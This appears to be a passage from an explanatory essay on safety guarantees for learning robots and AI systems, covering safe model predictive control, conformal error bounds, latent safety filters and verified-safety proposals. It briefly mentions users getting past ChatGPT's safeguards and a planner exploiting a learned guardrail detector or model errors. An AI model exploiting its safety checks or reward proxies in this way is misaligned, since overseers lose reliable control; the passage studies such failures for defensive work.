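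| Car robot, goals, level 1 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 |

SPOWL lost little reward by avoiding hazards on the two level 1 tasks, but on the other two its return was half of TD-MPC2's or less. It also committed a great many violations during training before reaching its low final costs. On the first task, the cost averaged 0.0133 per step over the whole of training, or roughly 66,000 in total over 5 million steps, which is tolerable in a simulator but unacceptable for a robot working near people.

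### Planning so that a way back always exists

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner with a proof of safety during learning. The engineer supplies a rough model of the dynamics, a permitted region of states, and a smaller safe region with a backup controller that keeps the system inside it. For a self-driving car, the permitted region might be a motorway lane, and the safe region might be the middle of that lane at low speed.

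The agent uses a Gaussian process to learn the rough model's error. If the true error is smooth enough, and the engineer knows a bound on how complicated it can be, the Gaussian process gives intervals that contain the error everywhere with high probability. For each step of a plan, the planner computes an ellipsoid large enough to contain every next state that the intervals allow. It accepts the plan only if every ellipsoid lies inside the permitted region and the last one lies inside the safe region.

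The condition on the last ellipsoid keeps the robot safe from one step to the next. After the first action, the planner searches for a new plan. If it finds no acceptable one, the robot carries out the rest of the old plan, which ends in the safe region, and then switches to the backup controller. By the resulting theorem, if the system starts in the safe region, the error intervals hold, and the backup controller works as described, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the system never leaves the permitted region.

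The engineer supplies that safe region, and the theorem would still hold if the region included the flower bed. Koller and colleagues also acknowledge that a safe region and a backup controller are difficult to find for general systems. The delivery robot has an easy backup because it can stand still on the pavement, but a drone, or a kitchen robot holding a pan of hot oil over a child's head, cannot make itself safe by stopping.

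Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright while the agent gathered data. With a one-step horizon, the agent could hardly leave the safe region. Four steps worked best, and at five the ellipsoids grew so large that the planner became too cautious. The experiment used a fixed interval width because the theoretical width can be very large, so the proof does not strictly apply to the experiment. Their 2019 paper, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, added a cart-pole task with explicit safety constraints.

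Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, check a finished controller before anyone uses it. They compute every state the system could reach from a set of starting points, assuming worst-case model error within a fixed bound. If any of those states fall in a listed unsafe region, they work backwards from that region to find which starting points are still safe. The error bound comes from held-out transitions, so it may be too small for situations that the recorded data do not represent.

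### Error bounds for learned world models

Several recent methods use conformal prediction to bound the error of large neural networks, which do not provide intervals as Gaussian processes do. An engineer first measures the model's error on held-out transitions. With 99 measured errors, the probability that a new error is no larger than the 95th smallest is at least 95%. This holds for any model, provided that the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

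*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) applies this to MPC on a world model that predicts embeddings of camera images. It divides the allowed probability of failure equally among the steps of a run. For a 95% guarantee over 50 steps, each step may fail with a probability of at most 0.1%. This requires at least 999 measured errors, because with fewer the error bound is infinite. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) lets the bound vary with the state and action, on the assumption that nearby state-action pairs have similar errors. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) counts a policy as safe if none of the states it might reach, including the margin for error, is in the unsafe set.

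A planner can break the exchangeability that these bounds require, since it may choose an action because the model is wrong about it. *Pixels to Proofs* keeps plans within a region of familiar embeddings to reduce this risk, but its guarantee still assumes that errors during planning are exchangeable with the ones the engineer measured.

### Safety filters

A safety filter lets any planner, policy or human operator control the robot and steps in only when an action looks dangerous. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one for failures that are hard to write as a formula, such as spilling a bag of sweets. People label camera images as safe or failed, and a classifier $\ell$ learns to give failed states a negative score. The filter then computes a safety value inside the learned world model,

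$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z$ is the embedding of the current state and $z'$ the predicted next one. A negative value means that the robot will fail whatever it does. In one simulated test, an arm knocked two blocks over. The classifier recognised the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the safety value had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. If a proposed action would bring the value below a small threshold, the filter replaces it with the action that keeps the value highest.

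The task in that test was to lift a third block from between the two. A policy trained with a penalty for toppling them still toppled them in 36% of 50 trials, even after the team had tuned its reward weights. The filter reduced this to 20% and raised safe successes from 64% to 80%. On a physical arm, the filter was tested with a policy that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag. It cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, but about a quarter of the runs still ended in a spill.

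Even a perfectly computed filter's safety assurance would depend on the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model without any right turns, and its filter then classified states as unrecoverable if only a right turn could prevent failure. Gaps in the data can also make a filter too optimistic. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that world models predict harmless outcomes in situations poorly covered by their training data, so the filter lets the robot proceed.

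*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested safety filters on a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone that was missing from the training data. An ensemble gave no warning because its members' predictions agreed, and the existing filters let the car crash. The paper's new filter compares each prediction with what the camera shows one step later. When the error grows, the filter considers a wider range of possible states around the next prediction and acts on the worst safety value among them. It detected the mismatch and steered the car away in time.

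If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, their theorem limits, with high probability, the share of steps on which the prediction error exceeds the filter's margin. With the two error targets at 5% and an adaptation rate of 0.1, the limit for a 200-step run is about 15%, or 30 steps. The theorem does not rule out that one of those steps comes just before a collision. The filter also reacts only after an error has occurred, which is too late if the first unexpected error causes an accident.

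The people who label the images decide what these filters protect against, as *ReQueST*'s users did by labelling imagined behaviour. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user decides this while the robot is in use, by giving the filter an image of the situation to avoid. This makes it easy to forbid a new outcome, as long as the user thinks of it and an image can show it.

### Guarantees for AI systems in general

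*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same structure for all kinds of advanced AI systems. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The paper argues that testing alone cannot give enough confidence, noting that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

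"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks types of world models and safety specifications by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a trained black-box simulator at level 1 to formally verified simplifications of the laws of physics at level 4. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges at level 1, through hand-written rules for a few limited properties at level 3, to an account of everything people want at level 7. The learned world models in robot safety filters would be at level 1.

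Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough by arguing that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe over $n$ steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. They also argue that if an AI system could carry out dangerous plans reliably, that would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because such a system needs to predict only the effects of the plan it chooses, whereas a verifier has to bound the side effects of everything the system might do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the approach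 among its research priorities but says that such models "remain challenging to construct".

Yann LeCun has proposed a planner with built-in safety costs and no verifier. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent that chooses actions by minimising a cost over futures predicted by a world model. The designers fix part of this cost, and training cannot change it. LeCun has since argued for guardrail costs, which the planner would have to keep low whatever its task. If the planner simply adds them to the task's cost, they are penalties and must outweigh anything the planner could gain on the task. If the world model predicts embeddings, a guardrail against hitting people would also depend on a learned detector, which the planner could exploit like any other learned part of a reward.

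### Who writes the specification

Words such as "harm" have no agreed boundary, and whether a piece of advice harms someone can depend on facts far outside the conversation. An engineer can substitute something measurable, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the specification can then fail in the same ways as a proxy reward, and that stronger planners need more accurate specifications. Learning the specification from people's judgements brings back the problems of learned rewards.

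Translating ordinary language into formal rules is not yet reliable either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents, found that the translations were usually well formed but often changed the original meaning. A verifier would then produce a valid proof about a different rule from the one intended.

The main reply is that forbidding a few outcomes is much easier than specifying everything people want. Engineers already write specifications for avoiding collisions and for keeping a drone within a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest others that seem achievable, such as requiring that a DNA synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens. A list of forbidden outcomes does not have to rank the outcomes it permits. A system can also satisfy the list completely and then gain nothing from optimising further, whereas a planner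 that maximises reward can always look for a little more.

A planner that maximises the task reward may still cause harms that the list leaves out. Suppose the delivery robot's owner forbids the flower bed, leaving two 8-step detours, one along the pavement and one across a neighbour's newly sown lawn. Both return 2, so the planner may choose either. Adding the lawn to the list would protect the lawn, but the planner could still cause other harms that are not listed. A short list therefore works best where people can name the serious harms in advance and the system has few other ways to cause damage. This is truer of a DNA synthesiser than of a household robot, for which Dalrymple and colleagues' example specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans".

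They also reply that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal objective too, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. Better AI systems could help by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two of them conflict, but people would still have to decide which was right.

Even with a correct specification, no finite formal verifier can certify every compliant case once the cases become complex enough, as *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves. A planner can preserve safety by carrying out only certified plans, but it then gives up some useful ones. Blocking single actions is a weaker safeguard. The survey of language-model agents describes a study of simulated customer transactions in which a verifier intercepted most individually unsafe actions, but the agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely.
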